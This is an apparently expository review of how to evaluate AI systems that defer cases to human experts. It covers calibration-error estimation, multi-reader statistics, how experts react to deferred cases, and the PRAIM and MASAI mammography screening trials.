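Comparisons on the same dataset can also be unfair, because the more accurate of two perfectly calibrated classifiers will tend to look better calibrated. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) shows that the bias in a squared version of ECE falls as accuracy rises above 50%. In a bin of 32 cases, the average gap due to chance is 3.1 points for a classifier that is right 95% of the time, compared with 5.6 points for one that is right 80% of the time.

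The ECE can look reassuringly small when a finding is rare. If a finding is present in 1.3% of X-rays and the classifier outputs 0.013 for every X-ray, chance would typically produce a gap of only about half a percentage point between that output and the observed rate in a sample of 324. But the sample would include about four patients with the finding, far too few to show how the classifier performs on such patients.

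### Better estimates of calibration error

In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), Roelofs, Cain and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with 200 cases and 15 bins each time. The standard calculation consistently gave a large calibration error. They found that bins with equal numbers of cases produce less bias than bins of equal width, and they recommended two further corrections.

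The first, the debiased estimator, subtracts an estimate of what chance adds to each squared gap. In the bin above, chance adds 0.8 × 0.2 / 32 = 0.005 on average, and the subtraction leaves an average of about zero. The second, ECE-sweep, starts with two bins and adds more until the observed rates no longer rise from each bin to the next. The debiased estimator worked better for perfectly calibrated models, and ECE-sweep worked better for miscalibrated ones.

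The choice of calibration-error estimator can change which recalibration method an analyst picks. Roelofs and colleagues compared three recalibration methods on ten image networks. The method with the lowest standard ECE also had the lowest true error, by their best estimate, for three of the networks. With ECE-sweep, this held for seven.

*V-ECE* (2026) proposes fitting the recalibration on one part of the data and measuring how much it improves the score on another. A poorly fitted recalibration can only lower this estimate, so the estimate tends to be too low, unlike ordinary ECE, which tends to be too high. An analyst can also check a published ECE by simulating it a thousand times, each time with new labels drawn at random from the classifier's probabilities. If the published ECE falls within the simulated range, the dataset provides little evidence of miscalibration.

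Using fewer bins reduces noise but hides errors that cancel within a bin. For M bins and n cases, Hanada and Futami derive an error bound with a binning term proportional to 1/M and a sampling term proportional to √(M/n). To balance the two, M should grow in proportion to the cube root of n. The cube root is about 7 for 324 cases and 22 for 10,000, but the best M also depends on constants that vary with the classifier. With M chosen this way, halving these two terms takes eight times as many cases. The bound also includes a term for errors in the annotators' estimated error rates, which using more cases to compute the ECE does not reduce.

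### Sixty-five readings of one X-ray

The 324 Collab-CXR cases have 20,960 readings, about 65 per X-ray. All readings of an X-ray share one classifier output and one reference label, so for calibration they count as a single comparison. Treating each reading as a separate case would put about 2,100 in each bin and wrongly reduce the calculated standard error from 7 points to 0.9.

Extra readings do help in estimating the radiologists' average accuracy, but less than their number suggests, because readers tend to miss the same faint lesions. If two readers' errors on the same X-ray have a correlation of ρ, then N cases with K readings each are worth about

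NK / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent readings. With ρ = 0.3, the 20,960 readings are worth about 1,040. Even an unlimited number of readings of the same X-rays would be worth only 324 / 0.3 = 1,080.

Several findings on one X-ray, or several slides from one patient, cause the same problem. The usual remedy is a bootstrap that draws whole patients at random with replacement, keeps all of each patient's data, and recalculates the score many times. Answers given close together can also be related. When Mou and colleagues replayed crowd workers' sessions, they resampled blocks of ten consecutive answers to keep short lapses of attention intact.

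### More cases or more experts per case

Suppose a hospital can pay for 3,240 labels and wants to estimate, for a certain group of X-rays, the average share of its radiologists who would call each one positive. The true share is 90% for half of the X-rays and 50% for the other half. With 10 labels on each of 324 X-rays, the estimated average has a standard error of 1.3 points. With one label on each of 3,240 X-rays, the standard error is 0.8 points. Labelling more X-rays once is therefore better for estimating an average, as long as labels are the main expense. If each X-ray also needs a biopsy or a year of follow-up, another label on the same X-ray may be much cheaper than adding a new one.

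Measures that compare whole label distributions case by case need more experts. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) used patterns from five datasets of tweets, comments and chatbot conversations to simulate two models, one that answered like the human annotators and one with added noise. They varied the number of items and the labels per item within a fixed budget, and checked when a significance test could distinguish the models. For every dataset, 1,000 labels or fewer were enough with at least one measure, almost always with more than ten labels per item. The best balance between items and labels per item depended on the measure, and measures that use the full distribution benefited most from extra labels per item.

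A thousand labels will not always be enough. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that several of the few existing datasets with many ratings per item still have too few. In simulations in the 2024 version of that paper, a test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 labels, when the measure was mean absolute error. More labels are needed to distinguish models that perform similarly, which probably explains part of the difference from the figure of a thousand. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that measurements of how polarised annotators are improved little beyond about 20 annotators per item.

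### Multi-reader, multi-case analysis

When comparing two imaging methods, or reading with and without computer help, radiology researchers have long wanted results that hold for other radiologists as well as other patients. Multi-reader, multi-case analysis therefore treats both the readers and the cases as random samples.

Suppose J readers each read the same N cases under two methods. The variance of the average difference in accuracy is

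R/J + C/N + E/(JN).

R measures how much the benefit varies between readers, C how much it varies between cases, and E the remaining variation for particular readers on particular cases. An analysis that treats the readers as fixed leaves out the R term, so its result applies only to the readers who took part. The table shows both standard errors, in percentage points, for standard deviations of 6 points between readers, 30 between cases and 40 for the remaining variation.

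| Readers | Cases | Standard error for these readers only | Standard error for other readers too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 600 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 300 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Testing the same ten readers on ten times as many cases makes the result for those readers very precise, but helps much less in predicting the benefit for an eleventh reader. With only three readers, researchers can hardly estimate R, the variation between readers. If most of the uncertainty comes from the readers, a 95% interval based on three people extends about 4.3 standard errors on either side of the estimate, instead of the usual 2.

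A bootstrap version draws readers and cases separately, both with replacement, and keeps the answers that the drawn readers gave on the drawn cases. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tested how much this matters for machine learning benchmarks. They used 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by the same 123 people, and again compared a simulated model that matched the raters with a noisier one. They also tried the alternative of drawing raters afresh for each conversation, which ignores each person's habits.

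With 30% of the noisier model's answers altered and a budget of 5,000 ratings, the smallest p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 when the test left out the raters' habits and 0.045 when it included them. With 20% altered, 25,000 ratings were enough for significance when the test left out the habits, but 50,000 were too few when it included them. In a second dataset, the same people rated all 20 social media comments in a batch. Keeping the batches together raised the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500. These raters judged safety and toxicity, so the figures do not transfer directly to radiology, but specialists also have habits that carry over from case to case.

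A deferral system's router learns the strengths of the recorded experts. A claim about new experts therefore requires training the system with some experts and testing it with others, in addition to resampling the test answers.

### Experts unlike the recorded ones

Multi-reader analysis covers only readers who resemble those in the sample, so it can't show what would happen in a hospital whose doctors have different skills or training. Suppose a classifier is right on 85% of a group of X-rays and the recorded radiologist on 90%, so the system learns to defer the whole group. If a colleague who is right on only 80% takes over, deferring produces 5 fewer correct answers per hundred than the classifier would, instead of 5 more. A specialist in another field could be just as accurate on average but weak on the cases the system defers. Mou and colleagues point to a 2024 method by Tailor and colleagues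 that is designed to adapt to experts who weren't in its training data.

A ranking of models can be stable even when the experts are not interchangeable. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found large disagreement between pools of annotators on individual items, but the ranking of six models hardly changed. The paper attributes that stability mainly to how far apart the models were, and warns that it may not hold for a longer list.

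The same expert's performance can also change within hours. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity fell from 82.7% early in the morning to 71.7% late in the morning. False alarms therefore rose from 173 to 283 per 1,000 healthy women. A deferral system trained only on the early readings would overestimate the specificity of the later ones.

### Deferral to experts who drift

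Mou and colleagues' system estimates the expert's current accuracy from her place in the session and whether her recent answers were right. It uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next. A simpler version has a separate defer output for each position in the session.

The main tests all use simulated experts. Besides the photographs and the general radiology pattern, the tests use an emergency-department pattern and three invented curves for a task that classifies tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither.

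| Test | Source of the expert's changing accuracy | Ordinary deferral | Recurrent version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, emergency department (AUC) | Fatigue study, amplified | 0.774 | 0.806 |
| Tweets, steady decline (accuracy) | Invented curve | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| Tweets, warm-up then fatigue (accuracy) | Invented curve | 91.1% | 92.5% |
| Tweets, improvement with practice (accuracy) | Invented curve | 93.0% | 93.9% |

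The fatigue study behind the X-ray test measured how closely the text of 117,402 preliminary reports by trainee radiologists matched the final versions, which is not a measure of diagnostic accuracy. Mou and colleagues rescaled the fatigue pattern to the accuracies of real CheXpert radiologists, 69.5% to 88.5%, and found the drift too small to change the deferral decisions over the week. They then amplified it until accuracy ranged from about 50% to 100%, which they call a stress test. On this evidence, ordinary fatigue might make little difference to a real deferral system.

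The researchers replayed the recorded answers of three crowd workers. The worker with the largest gain, number 454, had passed only 6 of 10 attention checks and had probably stopped paying attention, which hospitals would not want in an expert.

Most of the gain also depended on the expert following the same pattern in the test as in training. Withholding all feedback about the expert's recent answers lowered the score by at most 0.36 points. When the researchers lowered a simulated expert's accuracy by 15 points for five photographs, the advantage over ordinary deferral during the dip fell from 2.15 to 0.74 points for one worker's curve and from 0.90 to 0.15 for another's. When they extended sessions beyond the 50 steps used in training, the recurrent system did 1.6 points worse than ordinary deferral for one curve, with the expert 10 points less accurate than at step 50. The simpler version,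 which reused its last defer output, stayed ahead of ordinary deferral in every test with extended sessions.

A deferral system gets feedback on an expert's accuracy only from the cases it defers to them, so if it stops deferring to a tired radiologist, it can't detect when she has recovered.

### Deferral when the cases change

The cases may change while the experts stay the same, as when criminals adopt a new kind of fraud. If the classifier stays confident on payments it now often gets wrong, the system will keep cases it should pass to an analyst. In the retinopathy benchmarks, most uncertainty estimates failed to transfer to photographs from another country.

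Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that no single deferral rule is reliable under such changes. Their two methods choose between deferral policies by estimating epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having seen too few similar cases. Both also allow for unequal error costs, limits on analysts' time and a shortage of recorded human decisions. In fraud detection, both methods outperformed the existing methods they were compared with and improved calibration. Alves also led the work on FiFAR's synthetic analysts, so the experts here may well be synthetic too. If so, the result is better evidence for switching between policies than for how much a bank would gain by doing so.

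### What a benchmark paper should report

*Whose Gold?* could not analyse two of the four datasets it considered because their creators had discarded the annotators' identities. Publishing an anonymous identifier with every answer would avoid that. For others to interpret a score, a paper should also give:

- the number of patients, cases and positive cases, and how many cases fall in each calibration bin;
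- the ECE that a perfectly calibrated classifier would get on the same test set, next to the measured one;
- the source of the reference labels, and whether any tested expert contributed to them;
- each expert's training, number of cases and accuracy, with the order and time of the answers if known;
- which expert answers are recorded and which are simulated, in training and in testing;
- coverage, system accuracy, and the accuracy of the classifier and the experts on the same cases;
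- an interval that resamples both patients and experts, or a plain statement that the result applies only to the experts tested.

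## Whether deferral gains hold with experts at work

Using an expert's recorded answers to simulate deferral gives the right system accuracy only if the expert would have done as well on the same cases after an AI had passed them on. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) point out in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* that most earlier work on deferral assumed this. The people who gave the recorded answers usually labelled an ordinary mix of cases and didn't know that an AI would later determine which of their answers counted.

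An expert's individual answers on deferred cases can change without lowering the system's accuracy, as long as her accuracy on those cases stays the same. But a small fall in her accuracy can cancel the benefit of deferral. In the earlier example, the classifier was right on 90% of all cases. It kept 70% of them, and an expert who was right on 80% of the rest raised system accuracy to 90.5%. If her accuracy drops to 78% because the cases reach her by deferral, system accuracy is 89.9%, and the hospital would do slightly better with the classifier alone.

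### Why an expert might answer a deferred case differently

Deferred cases are harder than average, but this alone does not invalidate a test that replays an expert's recorded answers, because those answers are to the same hard cases. However, the expert originally saw those cases mixed with many easy ones. A day of only hard cases might tire her or keep her alert.

Deferral also changes the mix of classes that people see. Bondi and colleagues used photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. About 30% of such photographs show an animal, compared with 46% of the 1,297 that their AI deferred. Someone used to mostly empty photographs may look at them differently when nearly half show an animal. Their workload would also fall from about 109,000 photographs a month to about 1,000, so they could spend longer on each.

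Finally, experts can learn something about a case from the fact that it was deferred. Suppose 1% of X-rays show a certain disease, and a calibrated classifier defers every X-ray to which it gives a probability between 20% and 80%. At least 20% of the deferred X-rays then show the disease. A radiologist who knows this should be much readier to diagnose it than when she read the same X-rays mixed in with all the others. One who misunderstands the deferral might conclude that the AI found nothing.

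### Telling people that the AI deferred

Bondi and colleagues tested the effect of the message directly. On past data, individual volunteers were right on 96.1% of the photographs and the AI on 97.2%, and choosing perfectly between the two would have given 99.4%. The researchers chose a rule that deferred the 1% of photographs whose AI scores fell in one uncertain range.

They then recruited 198 people online and showed each 80 deferred photographs, chosen so that the AI's answer was right for half. A quarter of the photographs came with no message, a quarter with the message that the AI had deferred, a quarter with the AI's answer, and a quarter with both. The participants did not know that the AI had deferred all 80. The table gives their accuracy in per cent. The second row is approximate because it comes from averages over pairs of conditions.

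| | Not told that the AI deferred | Told that the AI deferred |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer hidden | 58.4 | 61.9 |
| AI's answer shown | about 56 | about 59 |

When the AI's answer was hidden, telling participants that it had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 points. Bondi and colleagues suggest that participants guessed the photographs were difficult and concentrated harder. Showing the AI's answer lowered accuracy overall. Without the deferral message, seeing a right answer raised accuracy by 5.1 points, while seeing a wrong one lowered it by 8.7 points. Participants tended to struggle with the same photographs as the AI and followed it more when they were unsure, so its wrong answers influenced them more than its right ones.

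A replayed test would therefore have underestimated a system that tells people when it defers but doesn't show them its answer. The comparison is inexact because even the participants who saw no message knew that an AI was involved. The participants were also not specialists. Two conservation experts who took the same survey did better when told about the deferral, but two people are very weak evidence, and Bondi and colleagues doubt that the pattern would hold for other tasks.

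The effect on a whole system's accuracy depends on the share of cases it defers. If a system defers 1% of photographs, a gain of 3.5 points on them adds 0.035 points overall. In a hospital that deferred 30% of cases, the same gain would add about one point.

### Clinicians who saw only some of the AI's predictions

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption with 259 clinicians from nine American states and found an effect in the opposite direction. The clinicians decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath with three common causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient can have any combination of these. The AI predicted each cause separately, so it could withhold one prediction and show the other two.

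In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, each clinician treated nine patients on screen, drawn from 45 real cases. The first three came without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw all the AI's predictions, while 134 saw "the model defers to you" in place of some. The researchers used the reference diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, and only about one in ten of the withheld predictions was right. The experiment therefore measures how clinicians react to deferral, not how well a system can choose what to defer. The reference diagnoses still rest on expert opinion, since they came from at least four physicians who had each reviewed the patient's full record.

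The table covers only the diagnoses for which the AI's prediction was one of those chosen for withholding.

| Treatment decisions | No AI | AI's prediction shown | AI deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

A replayed test would have used the 62% from the first column as the clinicians' accuracy after deferral, but the actual figure was 55%. That difference could be due to chance. The rise in missed treatments, from 31% to 42%, is statistically significant, and Jabbour and colleagues consider undertreatment potentially the more harmful error for these patients. If the expert in the earlier example also dropped 7 points, from 80% to 73%, system accuracy would be 88.4%, below the classifier's 90%.

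Some clinicians may have taken the deferral as a sign that the condition was absent. All those in the deferral group had first ticked a statement that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", but they could still have drawn the wrong conclusion later. Alternatively, the predictions on the screen may have drawn their attention to the other two conditions. Missed treatments rose by 2 points among clinicians who had used such tools before, compared with 13 points among the rest. This suggests that practice might solve the problem, but the experienced group also contained more physicians and fewer nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and the study was too small to test the difference.

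All the clinicians did the cases without AI first, so tiredness may have contributed to the later errors. They also knew that no real patient depended on their answers.

The two experiments are compatible, because Bondi and colleagues deferred whole photographs, which left no other predictions to distract people. People in both experiments seem to have regarded deferred cases as difficult. The clinicians rated them slightly harder than the cases without AI, yet did no better on them. It would be unwise to assume the direction of the effect for a new task without measuring it.

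One response is to have the system also learn which message to show. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that chooses whether to consult a person, what to show her, and how to combine her answer with the AI's. The method needs data on how people answer under each kind of message, which few expert datasets contain. Even Collab-CXR has no readings from radiologists who had been told that the AI deferred.

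### Human–AI teams compared with the better partner

Outside deferral, many experiments have compared human-AI teams with the human alone and the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 100 of them. On average, the teams did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which uses AI agents to find new studies and add them to the pool, gives a loss of 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52). The intervals overlap, so the larger loss isn't good evidence that teams have become worse.

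The average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI, the two together outperformed either alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance.

Comparing a human-AI team with the better of its two members is a demanding test, and chance makes it slightly harder to pass. If the person and the AI are each truly right on 80% of cases, and each measured accuracy has a standard error of 3 points, the higher measured accuracy will average 81.7%. A team that is also right on 80% would then appear nearly 2 points worse than its better member. But chance alone probably can't explain why the result depends on which partner is stronger.

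These experiments covered many ways of combining people and AI, so the average loss does not show whether deferral works. The pattern even gives deferral some support, because a good deferral system would let the AI handle the cases where it is stronger instead of asking a person to approve every answer.

Agarwal and colleagues come to a similar conclusion from the experiment behind Collab-CXR. Radiologists performed better on average when they saw the patient's history, but not when they saw the AI's predictions. The researchers attribute this to radiologists giving the AI's prediction too little weight and wrongly treating it as independent of what they had seen for themselves.

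To see why the second mistake matters, suppose the probability of pneumonia is 50% before anybody looks at the X-ray. A radiologist sees a shadow that raises it to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The AI also outputs 80%, because of the same shadow. Its output adds no new information, so the right answer is still 80%. If she treats the two judgments as independent, she multiplies 4 by 4, gets odds of 16 to 1, and becomes 94% sure. Giving the AI too little weight would partly offset the error here, but would do harm whenever the AI had detected something she had missed.

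Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, the best design gives each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. This is hard to reconcile with the deferral study by Sun and colleagues on the same dataset, where the whole gain came from the option of an AI-assisted radiologist, and it is another reason to treat that study's 97.5% accuracy with caution. However, the radiologists in the study by Agarwal and colleagues received cases at random, so the predicted benefit of delegation rests on the same assumption as any replayed test, that radiologists would read a case the same way if an AI had declined it.

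### Breast screening on past mammograms

Breast screening is the best place to compare retrospective predictions with practice. In Europe, two radiologists usually read each mammogram. In Germany, if either finds it suspicious, they discuss it in a consensus conference to decide whether to recall the woman for further tests.

A retrospective study by Leibig and colleagues in 2022 tested decision referral, in which the AI classifies mammograms it is confident are normal or highly suspicious and refers the uncertain ones to radiologists. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that this gave better results than either the AI or the radiologists alone. Most deferral benchmarks also use the AI's confidence to decide who answers.

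Retrospective screening studies have verification bias because nobody recalled the women whose mammograms only the AI would have flagged. Long follow-up reduces this bias. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's mammography AI on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service, with 39 months of follow-up. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with the AI reduced reading time by 32% and raised cancer detection by 17.7%.

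The researchers then ran the AI at 12 screening sites, without letting it affect anyone's care. The new data differed enough from the old that they had to set new thresholds. With the original thresholds, a deferral system could have deferred too many or too few mammograms from the first day, however well it had scored on past data.

### PRAIM in Germany

Eisemann and colleagues studied a form of decision referral in the German screening programme between July 2021 and February 2023. The study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. The AI tagged 57% of the mammograms as normal. If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious 1.5% to be normal, a "safety net" displayed a warning, marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The software showed no prediction for the rest.

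Two radiologists read every mammogram, and the AI never decided a case alone. Each radiologist chose whether to open the mammogram in the AI software or in an ordinary viewer. A woman counted as part of the AI group if at least one of her radiologists used the AI software. Tissue from a biopsy or operation confirmed the cancers.

After statistical adjustment, the radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI support and 38.3 without it.

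The adjustment makes a large difference, since the raw detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0. Some radiologists had read the mammograms tagged normal in the AI software and then switched to the ordinary viewer for the others, which left the AI group with fewer cancers to find. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving the most weight to mammograms that radiologists were about equally likely to read either way. They checked the correction by running the same analysis on a comparison where the AI should have had no effect, and found a difference of 0.8%. That small difference is reassuring, but its interval runs from −9.9% to 11.6%, so some bias could remain. The researchers' affiliations include Vara, the company that makes the AI.

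Most of the gain seems to have come from the safety net. Radiologists who accepted its warning found 204 cancers, or 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with a total gain of about 1.0 per 1,000, though the second radiologist might have found some of these cancers anyway. In these cases the AI's warning led radiologists to reconsider an answer they had already given, a step that the usual deferral benchmarks don't include.

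Eisemann and colleagues also calculated results for a scenario much closer to deferral, in which nobody read the mammograms tagged normal. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, with 15% fewer recalls and 57% fewer mammograms to read. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 mammograms tagged normal in the AI group, about one in 7,700.

But this calculation reuses the decisions radiologists made on the other 43% of mammograms while reading the full workload. If they read only those mammograms, they would find cancer in about 14 of every 1,000 women instead of 6, and nobody knows whether their accuracy would change. The calculation also can't count cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. These may appear only years later, and PRAIM's minimum follow-up was 200 days.

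### MASAI in Sweden

The MASAI trial avoids both the selection problem and the short follow-up. It randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*). In the AI group, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which were roughly a tenth of the total.

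The radiologists could see the scores. For scores of 8 and above, they could also turn on marks around suspicious areas after first looking at the mammogram without them. They were told to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. The AI determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, but radiologists made every recall decision.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results after two years of follow-up. Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The table combines the two reports and takes its interval cancer counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

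| | AI-supported | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists with AI support did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, with no loss of specificity. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower in the AI group, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. Because the upper limit is below a 20% increase, the result meets the trial's standard for showing that AI support is not appreciably worse, but it doesn't show that AI support reduces interval cancers.

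The reference standard is much stronger than in most expert-labelled datasets. Pathology reports confirmed the cancers, and follow-up revealed many that the radiologists had missed. Sensitivity is still hard to interpret because its denominator includes only cancers that were eventually found. The AI group had 76 more cancers detected at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Since the groups were alike at the start, many of the other 65 probably have undetected counterparts in the control group. Some of those would appear at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive in situ cancers, which makes it less likely that the extra cases were mostly harmless.

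According to an expert comment in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women*, the trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in a single country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have nevertheless begun to introduce AI-supported screening.

### Do the field results confirm the retrospective ones?

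The answer depends on how closely the field studies resemble deferral as researchers test it on recorded data.

| | Deferral in a typical benchmark | PRAIM | MASAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads cases the AI is confident are normal | Nobody | Two radiologists, who may see the "normal" tag | One radiologist, who sees the risk score |
| Who reads uncertain cases | One expert | Two radiologists, with no AI opinion | One or two radiologists, with the risk score |
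| Who makes the final decision | AI or expert | Radiologists | Radiologists |
| How the comparison works | Same cases scored under each system | Radiologists chose when to use AI | Random assignment |
| Reference | Often expert opinion | Biopsy or surgery, at least 200 days | Pathology and cancer registry, two years |

On a favourable interpretation, the retrospective studies correctly predicted that an AI could take over much of the reading without missing more cancers. In MASAI, the AI replaced the second reader for about nine in ten women, and radiologists found more cancers. PRAIM divided mammograms into normal, suspicious and uncertain, as decision referral does, and detection rose there too. We would not expect these results if radiologists at work reacted to the AI as badly as the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment.

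On a sceptical reading, these studies did not test deferral. In the field studies the AI decided no cases alone, so neither study measured how often it would be right on cases left to it. Nor did any radiologist work only on cases that the AI had deferred. MASAI is closer to a study of AI-assisted reading, and its design can't separate the effect of sending fewer mammograms to a second reader from the effect of showing radiologists the AI's scores and marks.

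For deferral, the sceptical reading seems better. The field results are strong evidence that an AI can rank mammograms by risk and that radiologists can make good use of the ranking, but only indirect evidence that the AI could safely decide alone. They also don't conflict with the average loss that Vaccaro and colleagues found, because both field studies compared AI-supported radiologists with radiologists alone. Neither included a group in which the AI made all the decisions, so it is unknown whether the radiologists and the AI together did better than the AI would have alone.

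A direct test would be to randomly assign some women to a group in which nobody reads the mammograms that the AI tags as normal. In PRAIM, radiologists found 45 cancers among 262,055 such mammograms, or about 17 per 100,000. Leaving 100,000 of them unread would delay the diagnosis of roughly 17 cancers and save about 200,000 readings. The same trial could check the replay assumption if the AI were run on every mammogram in both groups. If radiologists found cancer equally often among the remaining mammograms whether or not they also read the ones tagged as normal, that would support the retrospective calculations, which have not yet been tested this way.
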